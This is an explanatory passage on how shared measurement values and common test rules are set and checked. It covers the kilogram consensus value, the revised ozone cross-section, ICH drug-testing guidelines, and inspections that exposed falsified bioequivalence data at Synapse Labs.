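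Agreement among the sphere laboratories is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their results are not fully independent. Taiwan's institute measured only the surface layer of its sphere. PTB supplied the volume, the spacing of the atoms and their average mass, and had also calibrated the samples that Taiwan's institute used to study the surface. Japan's institute relied on values for the crystal from an earlier international project, and one of PTB's two spheres came from that project too. An error in these shared values could shift several results in the same direction. Comparison with Kibble balances, which contain no silicon sphere, could reveal such an error.

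### The consensus value

If NRC and PTB had issued certificates from their own experiments in 2021, a customer of both would have received two kilograms that differed by 50 micrograms. The institutes avoided this by agreeing to use a common "consensus value", a kind of international average kilogram, instead of their own results. Calibrations have used this value since 1 February 2021, and the arrangement is self-enforcing, like the common units.

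The consensus value is the plain average of the last three reference values. For the first consensus value, the committee had only one key comparison, from 2019, so it added results from the last use of the old prototype in 2014 and a trial comparison in 2016. On the scale of the table, the three values were 0 micrograms for 2014, +12 for 2016 and −19 for 2019. Their average gave a consensus value of 1 kilogram minus 2 micrograms. It fell to 1 kilogram minus 7 micrograms in March 2023.

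For 2026 the three reference values average −14.9 micrograms, which would have meant a change of about 8 micrograms. The committee's rules allow it to limit each change to 5 micrograms, so that the value stays steady while experiments improve and the group of participants changes. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) explains that the committee's task group applied this limit, and the value has been −12 micrograms since 1 March 2026. This figure expresses the mass of the old prototype, which now counts as 12 micrograms short of a kilogram.

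The committee chose the standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms instead of calculating it. The figure is typical of a mature experiment and large enough to bring the most precise experiments into agreement. NRC, whose own uncertainty in 2024 was 12 micrograms, therefore accepts a larger uncertainty for the sake of uniformity.

Averaging across years works only if BIPM's mass unit remains stable between comparisons. BIPM keeps twelve working standards for this purpose. It uses six regularly, three once a year and three once every five years, so that it can detect wear on the most frequently used standards by comparing them with the others. It estimates that its mass unit was stable to within 5 micrograms between 2019 and 2025.

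The average itself has been less steady, shifting by about 30 micrograms between the 2016 trial and the later comparisons, according to minutes published by BIPM (2022). The 2019 reference value had a standard uncertainty of only 7.5 micrograms, but that figure depends on the assumption that the laboratories' errors are independent.

### When institutes may use their own kilograms

The committee set four conditions for ending the consensus value:

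- At least five experiments must agree with the reference value and produce consistent results in two consecutive comparisons, with standard uncertainties of 40 micrograms or less.
- At least three of these must have uncertainties of 20 micrograms or less.
- The experiments must include two independent methods.
- The consensus value must lie within 5 micrograms of the latest reference value.

The 2024 results easily meet the last condition, since −12 is close to −10.7, but the second is harder to meet. Only NRC, PTB and the United States' NIST achieved 20 micrograms or less, with Japan just outside at 21. NRC's result lay 20.2 micrograms from the reference value, slightly more than the deviation's expanded uncertainty of 19.8, so on a strict reading only two institutes qualify. When the third value was about to take effect, BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from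 1 March* (2026) described the arrangement as continuing until agreement was satisfactory.

Even after that, institutes would have to keep taking part in key comparisons to support their capability claims.

### One number inside every ozone instrument

Ozone near the ground is a harmful pollutant, and monitoring stations usually measure it with ultraviolet light. A mercury lamp shines through a tube of air at a wavelength of 253.65 nanometres, which ozone absorbs strongly, and a detector records how much light gets through. If *A* is the absorbance (the natural logarithm of the light without ozone divided by the light with it) and *l* is the length of the light's path, the number of ozone molecules per unit volume is

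n = A / (σl)

The remaining quantity, σ, is the absorption cross-section, a measure of how strongly a single molecule absorbs the light. An instrument cannot determine it from the air it samples, so someone has to measure it separately and supply the value.

For decades almost everyone used the value that A. G. Hearn published in 1961, 1.147 × 10⁻¹⁷ square centimetres per molecule. In the 1980s American government scientists built it into a standard photometer, and NIST has since made more than 60 of these instruments for laboratories around the world. BIPM uses one as the reference for its international ozone comparison.

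If σ is 1% too high, every one of these instruments reports about 1% too little ozone. The comparison cannot detect this, because its reference has the same fault. The algebra applies to any comparison. Suppose that laboratory *i* reports

xᵢ = T + s + eᵢ

where *T* is the true value, *s* an error that all the laboratories share and eᵢ the laboratory's own error. The average is *T* + *s* + ē, where ē is the average of the individual errors. The laboratory's deviation from the average is therefore

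dᵢ = eᵢ − ē

The shared error, *s*, has disappeared. More participants and more repetitions would make ē smaller but would not reveal *s*. Finding it requires measuring the same quantity by a method that does not depend on the same number, material or design. Even then, a difference between two methods shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

### How chemistry exposed the error

One such method, gas-phase titration, mixes ozone with nitrogen monoxide, which reacts to form nitrogen dioxide. The laboratory calculates how much ozone was there by measuring how much nitrogen monoxide disappears or how much nitrogen dioxide forms. The result depends on standard mixtures of nitrogen monoxide, not on Hearn's number. A Japanese institute tried this in 2006 and BIPM about a decade later, and both found 2 to 3% more ozone than the standard photometers did.

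A task group of specialists then reviewed fourteen independent measurements of the cross-section from 1959 to 2016. Eleven of them relied on the pressure of nearly pure ozone and three on titration. The group found that nine of the fourteen also shared an error, because they had used short cells with nearly parallel windows. Some of the light bounced back and forth between the windows and so travelled further than the length of the cell, which made the measured cross-section about half a per cent too high on average. BIPM had demonstrated the effect in 2006 by comparing two photometers with different windows. The one with tilted windows, which reduce the effect, read 0.6% lower.

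The reviewers kept the published values but widened their uncertainties in the direction of each known bias. Their weighted average, published in 2019, was 1.1329 × 10⁻¹⁷ square centimetres, which is 1.23% below the old value and has about one-sixth of its uncertainty. Hearn's measurement received less than 2% of the weight. It was a reasonable measurement, since its stated uncertainty included the new value, but its error carried over into thousands of later readings.

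The new value may still be too high, since the Japanese and BIPM titrations imply cross-sections about 1.0% and 0.8% lower. Both differences are compatible with the measurements' uncertainties, and the third titration, made in Bremen in the 1990s, was too imprecise to settle the question. Because every instrument is meant to use the new value, comparing photometers will again fail to reveal any error left in it.

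### Changing the number everywhere

A monitoring network that adopted the new value alone would have reported more ozone than its neighbours for the same air. Each network therefore had a reason to keep the old value until the others were ready to switch, even after evidence showed it was wrong.

The metrologists solved this with a common date for the change, which began on 1 January 2025 and was due to finish before 1 January 2026. BIPM's comparison switched to the new value, and BIPM's *Global Transition to More Accurate Ground-Level Ozone Measurements Begins This Year* (2025) describes coordinated changes to the relevant international standards. In Switzerland, both providers of ozone calibrations agreed to offer only the new value from January 2025, according to Die Referenz (2025). By December, BIPM's *Measuring Together for Clean Air and Blue Skies* (2025) called the value "newly implemented".

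Most users can convert their old data by multiplying by 1.01293 (BIPM, 2024). This factor is slightly larger than the ratio of the two cross-sections because the standard photometers used a rounded form of Hearn's value. A station that would once have reported 69.5 parts per billion now reports 70.4 for the same air, which puts it over an unchanged limit of 70.

The switch could also create a false trend, since a station's record may jump by 1.3% on the day it is recalibrated. *Change in the value of the UV ozone absorption cross section* (Zellweger, Norris and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends labelling each dataset with the cross-section value used to calculate it. Without that label, a later reader could correct the same readings twice or mistake the jump for a rise in pollution.

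## How drug regulators agreed on common tests through the ICH

The national metrology institutes agreed to accept each other's certificates, but they could not require regulators to accept them. In drug testing, the regulators themselves negotiated the common methods with the companies whose products they evaluate.

Before a company may sell a new medicine, it has to convince a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the medicine is safe, that it works and that every batch will be of the same quality. The company runs and pays for the tests. It gives the drug to animals, then to volunteers and patients, and stores samples for months or years to see how well they keep. The regulator reviews the results and approves or refuses the drug.

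In the 1980s Europe, Japan and the United States each had their own rules for these tests, so a company that wanted to sell in all three often ran much the same study more than once. According to ICH's thirtieth-anniversary publication of 2021, the most urgent problem was stability testing, which measures how long a drug keeps, because each market expected its own set of studies. Regulators had also known for years that their rules on testing for harm to reproduction differed. At a 2014 symposium summarised in *Regulatory science*, Hiroshi Onodera of Japan's drug agency said that such differences delayed companies, which could leave patients in one country waiting for a drug already on sale in another, and led companies to use animals to repeat tests that had already been done.

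### From conference to association

Three regulators and three industry associations founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) in April 1990. The regulators were the European Commission, Japan's health ministry and the US FDA, and the associations represented research-based drug companies in the same three regions. The World Health Organization, Canada and the European Free Trade Association sent observers. IFPMA, the manufacturers' international federation, provided the secretariat. Moscou (2018) describes ICH as a response to the industry's complaint that differing rules created trade barriers and raised the cost of developing drugs.

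For its first two decades, ICH was a series of meetings overseen by a steering committee of regulators and companies. In 2012 the committee agreed that regulators should have the final say on guidelines. On 23 October 2015 the conference became a non-profit association under Swiss law, a legal form that gives it no authority over any state. At the same time, it replaced "Conference" with "Council" in its name and opened its membership to other regulators and industry groups. An Assembly of all members makes the main decisions, and a smaller Management Committee runs the association's affairs.

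ICH had eight members and two observers at the end of 2015. By late 2024 it had 23 members and 39 observers, according to Regulatory Focus' *ICH touts significant milestones reached this year* (2024). IFPMA is now an observer without a vote, but it can appoint an expert and an alternate to each working group (IFPMA, 2024).

ICH members had produced 67 guidelines by 2021. The first letter of each guideline's code shows its subject: Q for product quality, S for safety tests in animals and laboratories, E for trials in people, and M for subjects that cut across the other three.

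### From concept paper to guideline

Any member or observer can propose a topic. The Management Committee recommends some of the proposals, and the Assembly accepts or rejects those each June. A small working group then writes a concept paper, ideally within sixty days, that describes the problem and the issues to settle. It also writes a business plan that weighs the costs and benefits of a common rule. The guideline itself goes through five steps.

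| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts from regulators and industry write a technical document | The working group, by consensus |
| 2a | The members consider the document | Regulators and industry, by consensus |
| 2b | The document becomes a draft guideline for public consultation | Regulators |
| 3 | Regulators collect comments in their own regions and the working group revises the draft | The working group |
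| 4 | The Assembly adopts the final guideline | Regulators |
| 5 | Each region puts the guideline into its own rules | Each regulator for itself |

An industry association can withhold its consent at Step 2a, which may delay a draft or lead to changes in it, but the association has no formal veto. According to slides from the Pan American Health Organization, the Assembly votes only when it cannot reach consensus, and only regulators may vote on guidelines. Votes seem to be rare. As of 2021, the Assembly had accepted every new topic by consensus. ICH officials say experts settle their differences during evening meetings and well-timed coffee breaks.

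A regulator that dislikes a guideline can still adopt� it late, with changes or not at all at Step 5. This gives experts at Step 1 a reason to write a text that every major regulator can accept.

### Six months or twelve

In a chronic toxicity study, researchers give animals a drug every day for months to see whether long-term use harms them. Companies usually run one in a rodent, such as the rat, and one in a non-rodent, such as the dog. At the first ICH conference in 1991, regulators compared their rules and agreed that six months was long enough for rodents, but they did not agree on a length for non-rodents.

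European law accepted six-month chronic toxicity studies in animals, but companies developing drugs for all three regions had to run both six-month and twelve-month studies. At least one of the other two regulators must therefore have wanted twelve months. ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998) identifies only the European rule, but the exceptions the FDA later kept suggest that the agency was among those asking for twelve months.

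Each regulator reviewed its own records to see whether a single study length would be enough. Together they then examined sixteen cases that needed a closer look. In some, the second six months had revealed nothing new. In others, the regulators could not agree whether the two studies were similar enough to compare, since differences in design might have caused the different findings. In a number of cases, however, an effect not seen at six months had appeared by twelve. The regulators concluded that a nine-month study would have found, or could have found, these effects. They did not agree on how much the effects mattered for patients.

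The regulators settled on nine months. The guideline cites no nine-month study that confirmed the conclusion, and "could have" is a weak basis for it, because a nine-month study would miss an effect that first appears in the eleventh month. The choice was partly a bargain. Europe preferred the shorter study and another party preferred the longer one, but both gained from a common length, like countries A and B in the second weighing table, which each favoured their own method. Unlike drivers choosing a side of the road, the regulators could choose an option between the two.

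The regulators could also agree on how long to dose the animals even if they disagreed about what the findings meant, because the guideline sets only the test method. Each regulator still decides what damage should keep a drug off the market.

Both sides kept exceptions. Europe still accepts six months, and EUPATI (2015), a training programme for patients, reports the same exception in a later ICH guideline. The American exceptions allow both shorter and longer studies. According to FDA's *Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999), six months may be enough for drugs taken occasionally, such as those for migraine, and for some drugs against life-threatening diseases when doctors already have long experience of them in people. Twelve months may be more appropriate for long-term drugs whose approval rests on short trials and indirect signs of benefit, as with some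 AIDS treatments at the time. It may also be more appropriate for the first drug to act on a new biological target, because nobody knows what long exposure does.

All three regions therefore normally accept a nine-month study, although none requires that length in every case. A company that once dosed one group of dogs for six months and another for twelve can now dose a single group for nine. Under the guideline, companies also need not run a six-month study if they have already run a longer one. This rule removed some of the duplication without reducing safety, and Europe could have adopted it without the other regions.

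Regulators took about seven years to agree on this two-page compromise. They compared their rules in 1991, approved a draft in July 1997 and adopted the final version in September 1998. It took effect in Europe in May 1999, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999). The FDA followed in June.

### One dossier for every regulator

A company applies for approval with a dossier that can be many thousands of pages long. Before 2000, ICH had harmonized many of the tests but not the order in which companies presented the results. Guideline M4 set that order in the Common Technical Document, which has five modules. Module 1 contains each region's required forms and labels, Module 2 the summaries, Module 3 the chemistry and manufacture of the drug, Module 4 the animal and laboratory studies, and Module 5 the trials in people. Only Module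 1 differs between regions, so a company applying to three regulators can assemble the other four once. An electronic version followed in 2003, and several countries now require it.

M4, the common format for drug applications, comes as close to a pure coordination problem as anything ICH has done. Moving the animal studies from one volume to another loses no evidence, whereas cutting dosing from twelve months to nine may miss something the longer study would find. The regulators could choose almost any sensible order, and the benefit came from all using the same one. Companies had no motive to depart from the format in secret, since a reviewer would immediately notice material in the wrong module.

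Even so, regulators with established ways of handling applications had to change their computer systems and retrain their staff. The same kind of switching cost kept country B using its own weighing method. The format also doesn't make the contents acceptable everywhere. If one regulator wants an extra study, the company still has to run it and put it in the right module.

### What the implementation surveys found

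ICH expects its regulatory members to implement its guidelines, which it sorts into three tiers by urgency. A regulator should implement Tier 1 before it joins. This tier covers stability testing (Q1), the manufacture of active ingredients (Q7) and good clinical practice (E6), the rules for running trials. After joining, the regulator has to present a plan to implement Tier 2 within five years. Tier 2 consists of the common dossier, a shared dictionary of medical terms (M1) and three guidelines on reporting side effects (E2A, E2B and E2D). Tier 3 contains all the remaining guidelines, which a new member should implement as soon as it can.

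To find out whether this was happening, ICH hired the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a British organisation that works with regulators and companies. The industry associations had proposed the idea and supported a trial run in 2017. CIRS asked regulators what they had done and companies what their experience of those regulators had been. It assessed three things separately. *Implementation* means that the regulator declares the guideline in force. *Adequate implementation* means that the regulator made no unjustified changes to the text. *Adherence* means that its staff apply the guideline in daily work.

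| Survey | Authorities | Companies | Where uptake lagged or opinions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 | 32 | Electronic side-effect reports (E2B) and the electronic dossier (M8), on which companies and authorities partly disagreed |
| 2021 | 10 | 30 | Revised guidelines on reproductive toxicity (S5) and trial statistics (E9), and a new one on changes after approval (Q12) |
| 2024 | 19 | 26 | Revised guideline on cancer tests in animals (S1B), and newer ones on continuous manufacturing (Q13), drug levels in biological samples (M10) and selective collection of safety data (E19), among others |

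The 2019 survey is the best source on who altered the guidelines. Observers made changes most often, followed by newer members, while founding and long-standing members made them least often (Brennan, 2019, *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry*). Regulators altered Q1, Q7 and E2D more than most other guidelines. All the regulators that made changes considered them justified.

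The 2021 survey covered 55 guidelines, six newer members and four observers. Eglovitch (2021), in *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation*, lists the reasons electronic side-effect reports and the medical dictionary spread slowly. Some regulators lacked the capacity, did not understand the guideline or had conflicting rules at home, and the guidelines' additional requirements were another obstacle. Q12, a guideline from November 2019, has continued to lag. Lohani, in *Global Adoption Status and Implementation of ICH Guidelines Q12, Q2(R2), and Q14*, still called its implementation slow after a conference in October 2024.

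CIRS's 2024 survey covered 64 guidelines, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. All 19 authorities replied, as did 70% of the companies it approached. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that newer members' implementation of Tier 2 guidelines rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024. Their implementation of Tier 3 guidelines rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024, mainly because of Brazil, China and Turkey.

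The ten newer members differed widely. GMP Publishing's *ICH*, a trade publisher's summary of the results, gives a range of 40 to 100% for Tier 2, with nine of the ten at 80% or more, and 5 to 95% for Tier 3, with seven at 50% or more. These scores would average at least 76% for Tier 2 and at most 77% for Tier 3, so the reported totals of 73% and 79% cannot be plain averages of the ten. The totals must be based on a different selection of authorities or answers, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was.

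The founding and long-standing members had implemented 86 to 100% of a selected group of Tier 3 guidelines, but their adherence in practice ranged from 28 to 86%. Part of the gap may be because several of the guidelines were new, so companies and regulators had little practice to judge. The European Medicines Agency's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* cites the same survey as evidence that Europe implements and adheres to the guidelines adequately.

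ICH commissioned and paid for all this, and the regulators reported on their own implementation. They also had a reason to look good, because the Management Committee uses the results to decide which newer members may stand for election to it. The companies' answers, which generally agreed with the regulators', provide some check. But companies have much more reason to complain about a regulator that demands too much than about one that lets something pass. The definition of adequate implementation has the same bias. It treats a change as justified when it adds nothing to the regulatory burden, so a country could drop an inconvenient test and still meet the definition.

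### Trials that cover several regions

The companies' own survey of one guideline, E17, was less positive. E17, which ICH adopted in November 2017, explains how to plan a single clinical trial in several regions so that regulators in all of them can rely on it. Running a separate local trial in each country instead costs more and delays approval. Regulators sometimes have a reason to ask for a local trial, since people in different places may differ in genes, diet or medical care, and a drug may not work equally well everywhere.

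*Industry Survey on Implementation of ICH E17 Guideline* (Corriol-Rohou, Grimald and colleagues, 2021) reports a summer 2020 survey of fifteen members of EFPIA, the European industry association, about seven countries. Companies often said that regulators in Japan and China always asked for local trials. Four companies had noticed a change in China's requests since E17, which the article treats as encouraging. One had noticed a change in Japan's, and none had in South Korea's. Respondents also wanted regulators to make more use of pooling, in which a trial combines patients from, say, Japan, China and South Korea into one East Asian group large enough to analyse.

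Fourteen of the fifteen named local law or regulation as a leading obstacle. A drug agency's expert can agree at an ICH meeting that one trial should serve for several countries even when a statute at home requires a local one. Companies also had more to learn, because most did not use ICH's training materials on E17 and some did not know they existed.

Fifteen companies are a small sample, and all of them would save money if regulators stopped requiring local trials. They answered less than three years after ICH adopted E17, when some countries were still implementing it. EFPIA's *ICH E17 Advocacy Toolkit* (2021) concentrates on China, Japan and South Korea because the association received little data on the other four countries. The survey is most useful when contrasted with ICH's own. Japan is a founding member of ICH and belongs to the group with the highest implementation rates, but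 a regulator can implement E17 and still ask for a local trial.

### What ICH can enforce and what regulators can

ICH has little power to enforce its guidelines on regulators. It cannot fine a member or overrule it, and no court can order a country to accept a nine-month study. But it can keep out an applicant that has not implemented the Tier 1 guidelines, publish each member's progress, and make election to the Management Committee depend on that record. These incentives matter most to newcomers, because the founders already have permanent seats.

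In its notice on chronic toxicity studies, the FDA says that the guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, and that a company may take another approach if that approach satisfies the law. But the company cannot legally sell the drug without approval. If it skips the recommended nine-month study, it has to persuade the FDA that the study was unnecessary, and it may lose years if it fails. Running the study is usually safer, so companies tend to follow the guidance even though it is not legally binding.

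How much a regulator can demand on its own depends on the size of its market. Suppose a local trial costs 20 million. A company will pay for it in a country where it expects the drug to earn 300 million, but not in one where it expects 10 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a large country can insist on local trials and still get new drugs, while a small one that did the same might wait years for them or never get them. Small countries therefore lose more by departing from the common methods, and they need little outside pressure to follow them. Japan and China have large enough markets to make exceptions, so the pressure on them has to come from companies, other regulators and their own patients.

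This pressure does not correct a common method that is too weak. If all the regulators accept a test that misses some harmful drugs, companies save money, regulators finish sooner, and neither has an immediate reason to object. As with the old ozone value, comparing countries' practices would not reveal the fault.

### Industry influence and looser tests

In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), Abraham and Reed, the best-known critics of ICH, examined the common claim that harmonization would make new drugs available sooner while maintaining or even raising safety standards. That study of cancer tests and their broader work on toxicology, *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, support the critical view that industry helped write the ICH guidelines and that some safety tests became less demanding as a result.

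To test whether a drug causes cancer, companies traditionally gave it to at least 500 ordinary mice for two years. ICH's guideline S1B allowed them to use genetically altered mice instead, with fewer than half as many animals and a study of six months. Regulators had also asked for the highest dose the animals could tolerate, which was sometimes enormous. Another guideline, S1C, let companies stop raising the dose once the animals' exposure reached 25 times that of patients.

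The dispute is over whether the newer tests find fewer dangerous drugs. If a drug causes a tumour in each animal with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one tumour among *n* animals is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, a group of 50 animals gives a 64% chance and a group of 25 gives 40%. But researchers altered the mice to make them more prone to tumours. If that raised *p* to 5%, the group of 25 would give a 72% chance, higher than the larger group's 64%. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real test also has to separate the drug's effect from tumours that arise by chance. Still, counting animals or months is not enough to decide which test is better. That requires measuring how reliably each test identifies drugs known to cause cancer, and the answer may differ between kinds of drug.

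Abraham and Ballinger argue that regulators adopted the short tests partly, and perhaps mainly, for reasons other than progress in toxicology and genetics. In their account, scientists in powerful American government institutes campaigned for molecular methods while the drug industry pressed its own interests. The tests may still be good, but this history is a reason to seek evidence from people who had no stake in them.

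ICH's anniversary publication defends the shorter and smaller studies in general terms but does not discuss the critics' case in detail. Its contributors argue that many of the old animal tests, such as studies of single large doses in two species, gave regulators no useful information, and that the newer guidelines spare those animals while keeping patients safe. In response to concerns about industry influence, ICH can point to the reforms of 2012 and 2015, which left the final decision to regulators. Regulators also have a good reason for relying on industry's experts, because companies hold much of the data on how the tests perform.

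However, the final vote is a limited safeguard, because the experts decide much of a guideline's content when they write the draft. Public consultation is supposed to bring in everyone else, but when the FDA invited comments in 1997 on the nine-month study, it received none and changed nothing. In the anniversary publication, Lembit Rägo, who leads an international council of medical science organisations, proposed that ICH set up a fund for outside research on the effects of its guidelines, so that decisions would rest more on evidence and less on expert opinion.

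The nine-month compromise gives the critics some support. It shortened the test for regulators that had asked for twelve months, even though the joint review had found effects that appeared only after six months. But the FDA kept the longer study available for the drugs it knew least about, and Europe's minimum did not fall.

ICH handled its next large change to cancer testing more cautiously. In 2012 it began to examine whether experts could predict a drug's cancer risk from shorter studies and their knowledge of how the drug works, which would make the two-year rat study unnecessary for some drugs. ICH evaluated this approach for eight or nine years before releasing the draft of the revised S1B. In the 2024 survey, S1B was among the guidelines that regulators, including the founders, were slowest to put into practice.

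## Falsified drug-test data and the inspections that found it

In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States and ran more than a third of the country's toxicology tests. It tested drugs, pesticides and food additives on animals for companies that had to show regulators their products were safe. After the FDA noticed inconsistencies in the laboratory's data, an FDA expert visited and found animals in unhealthy conditions, incomplete data and fabricated records, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a history from RQA, an association of quality-assurance professionals. A wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories.

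The US Environmental Protection Agency had approved some pesticides based on the company's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting. In October 1983 a federal court convicted three former company officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government, as the EPA announced when it issued its own laboratory rules.

The problem was how laboratories carried out and recorded the tests, not the test methods themselves. A method can specify how many rats to dose and for how long, but it cannot stop a technician from recording a weight for a dead rat. The FDA therefore issued rules on *good laboratory practice*, which took effect in June 1979 and govern how a laboratory is run rather than which tests it uses. Each study must have a written plan, a director responsible for it, and an archive of the original data. A quality-assurance unit that took no part in the study must check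 the work.

### What OECD members must accept

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data in 1981. It requires member governments to accept safety data on chemicals from another member country if the laboratory followed the OECD Test Guidelines, which set the methods, and the OECD principles of good laboratory practice. According to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021), this requirement covers non-clinical data, which excludes trials in people. Countries outside the OECD can also join the system.

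The decision legally binds governments, unlike the metrologists' arrangement or the ICH guidelines, but each government still decides for itself whether a chemical is too dangerous to sell.

Governments accept each other's data because they check each other's inspectors. Under a second OECD decision, from 1989, each country runs a monitoring programme that inspects its own laboratories and audits some of their completed studies. Inspectors from other countries evaluate that programme on site, partly by watching the national inspectors at work in a laboratory. A Japanese regulator therefore relies on German inspectors instead of having to visit German laboratories itself.

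The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimated the savings at more than 309 million euros a year, a figure the organisation still uses. An earlier OECD estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was about 177 million after deducting the costs of taking part. The OECD produced both estimates for its own chemical safety programme as a whole, in which data acceptance plays the largest part.

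### Good clinical practice

Trials in people follow *good clinical practice* (GCP), which ICH set out in guideline E6. GCP relies on source records, where a fact is first recorded, such as a nurse's note of when a blood sample was taken or the original file from a measuring instrument. Anyone who doubts a figure in the final report should be able to trace it to a source record.

Three groups check that the reported data match the source records. The sponsor, the company that commissions the trial, sends *monitors* to do this while the trial is running. *Auditors* examine whether the trial followed its plan and the rules. They do not work on the trial, but the sponsor usually hires them too. *Inspectors* come from the regulator and are the only group with no stake in the drug's approval.

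ICH adopted the third revision of E6 in January 2025, and the FDA published it that September. The revision puts more emphasis on computer records, according to GaBI Online's *ICH adopts Good Clinical Practice Guideline for clinical trials* (2025). It adds language on data governance, adds sections on the security and validation of computer systems, and covers the review of metadata, such as the log of who changed an entry and when. An inspector can use this log to find a result that someone deleted or overwrote.

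### How a bioequivalence study works

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine that another company developed. Its maker can run a *bioequivalence study* instead of repeating the original trials in patients. The study is meant to show that the generic delivers the active ingredient into the blood at about the same rate and in about the same amount as the original. Too much of the ingredient in the blood could cause more side effects, and too little could make the drug less effective, according to the *Assessment report* (2022) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

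In a typical study, each healthy volunteer takes the generic and the original at different times, far enough apart for the first dose to leave the body. Staff draw blood perhaps fifteen to twenty times after each dose, and a laboratory measures the concentration of the drug in every sample. Regulators look mainly at the peak concentration (Cmax) and the area under the curve of concentration over time (AUC), which reflects how much of the drug the body absorbed.

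The statistician divides each volunteer's figure for the generic by the figure for the original and takes the logarithm of the ratio. If the *n* logarithms have the mean *d* and the standard deviation *s*, the 90% confidence interval for the average ratio is

exp(d ± t × s/√n)

Here *t* depends on the number of volunteers and is about 2.02 for six. Real studies use a slightly longer formula that accounts for the order of the doses. The product passes if the whole interval lies within 80–125%. Because 1 divided by 0.80 is 1.25, the outcome is the same whichever product is the numerator.

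### Why copied samples pass, and how they show

Suppose a generic really produces a peak about 30% higher than the original. The figures below are invented, and a real study would need more than six volunteers.

| Volunteer | Ratio of peaks, honest samples | Ratio of peaks, three volunteers' samples copied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.97 |
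| 5 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **Average ratio** | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| **90% interval** | 1.20 to 1.41 | 1.01 to 1.20 |

With genuine samples, the generic clearly fails. In the right-hand column, someone took the blood that volunteers 2, 4 and 5 gave after the original drug and poured half of it into tubes labelled as the generic. The ratios for these three volunteers are then close to 1, and the generic passes. The laboratory used the agreed method and a well-calibrated instrument, and correctly measured what was in each tube. It might do very well in a comparison like those of the metrologists.

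Bioequivalence studies are unusually easy to cheat in this way because someone only has to make two sets of samples alike, rather than invent a benefit, as they would to fake the success of a new drug.

The copying leaves a trace in the full curves. These are volunteer 2's concentrations, in nanograms per millilitre:

| Hours after the dose | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
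| Original drug | 41 | 88 | 120 | 73 | 30 | 14 |
| Generic, honest samples | 35 | 121 | 168 | 95 | 47 | 17 |
| Generic, copied samples | 42 | 86 | 122 | 72 | 31 | 14 |

The copied samples stay within 4% of the original at every point. A person's body does not absorb and clear a drug that consistently on two different days, even when the two products are identical. Such a close match between two different volunteers seems even more unusual.

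A single match proves little, however, because a study with 40 volunteers produces 80 curves, and so 3,160 pairs that could match by chance. The points on a curve are also not independent, since a person who absorbs a drug slowly will do so throughout the curve. Suppose each curve has 16 points, and two curves have a one-in-four chance of matching closely at each independent point. If the 16 points carried only as much information as five independent ones, about three pairs would match by chance, whereas a chance match would be almost impossible if all 16 were independent. Analysts therefore give more weight to matches between curves with several peaks, where each rise and fall coincides, and to the same anomaly appearing in several studies.

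### Synapse Labs

Companies often pay a *contract research organisation* to run their bioequivalence studies. One such organisation, Synapse Labs in Pune, India, had tested over 400 medicines for companies in the European Union, according to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*.

The FDA became suspicious after analysing study data that drug companies had submitted. In its second letter to Synapse, in 2024, the FDA described pairs of volunteers in one study whose concentration curves followed each other through two or three peaks. Synapse replied that one such pair differed by 74% at the first measurable point and by 183% at the last. The FDA pointed out that the last concentrations were too low for the laboratory to measure reliably, and that the curves lay within 20% of each other at 13 of the 15 reliable points. Synapse also repeated its calculations without the suspect volunteers and found that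 the product still passed. The FDA rejected this defence because it did not explain why the curves overlapped.

In the same study, the laboratory had discarded valid results for several volunteers and replaced them with results from a repeat analysis. The product had failed with the original results but passed with the new ones. Synapse blamed a processing error, but it had reached that conclusion only after seeing the new results, and the supposed error had affected only some of the samples in a batch.

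Another study tested an iron product on four groups of volunteers, who took their first doses a few days apart. These are the ratios for total exposure:

| Group | Generic divided by original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.83 |

The interval for the first three groups combined reached 134%, well over the limit, and the study passed only with the fourth group included. The FDA calculated that chance would produce such differences between groups less than once in 10,000 times. That calculation does not show what caused the differences, and the agency wrote only that it remained concerned about possible manipulation. Its case against the company rested on the anomalies in all the studies together.

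European action on Synapse had started differently, with Spanish inspectors who made critical findings there in November 2020 and again in November 2022, according to EMA's *CHMP List of questions* (2023). They found irregular study data and poor control of documents and computer systems. EMA began reviewing all the affected medicines in July 2023, and the European Commission issued its binding decision on 24 May 2024, three and a half years after the first inspection. Most of the medicines lost their authorisation until their makers could supply better evidence.

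The FDA rejected all of Synapse's studies in June 2024 and told companies to repeat those that an approval depended on, but it left the drugs on the market. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) explains that the agency changed their rating to "BX", so doctors can still prescribe them but the FDA no longer recommends them as automatic substitutes for the brand-name drug. The two regulators used the same test and limit, and both distrusted the data, but they responded differently.

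Neither agency found evidence that the drugs had harmed anyone, but this is only mildly reassuring. In an earlier case, EMA noted that routine side-effect monitoring may not be designed to detect such a problem. A patient whose generic works slightly less well than the original may also never suspect the tablets.

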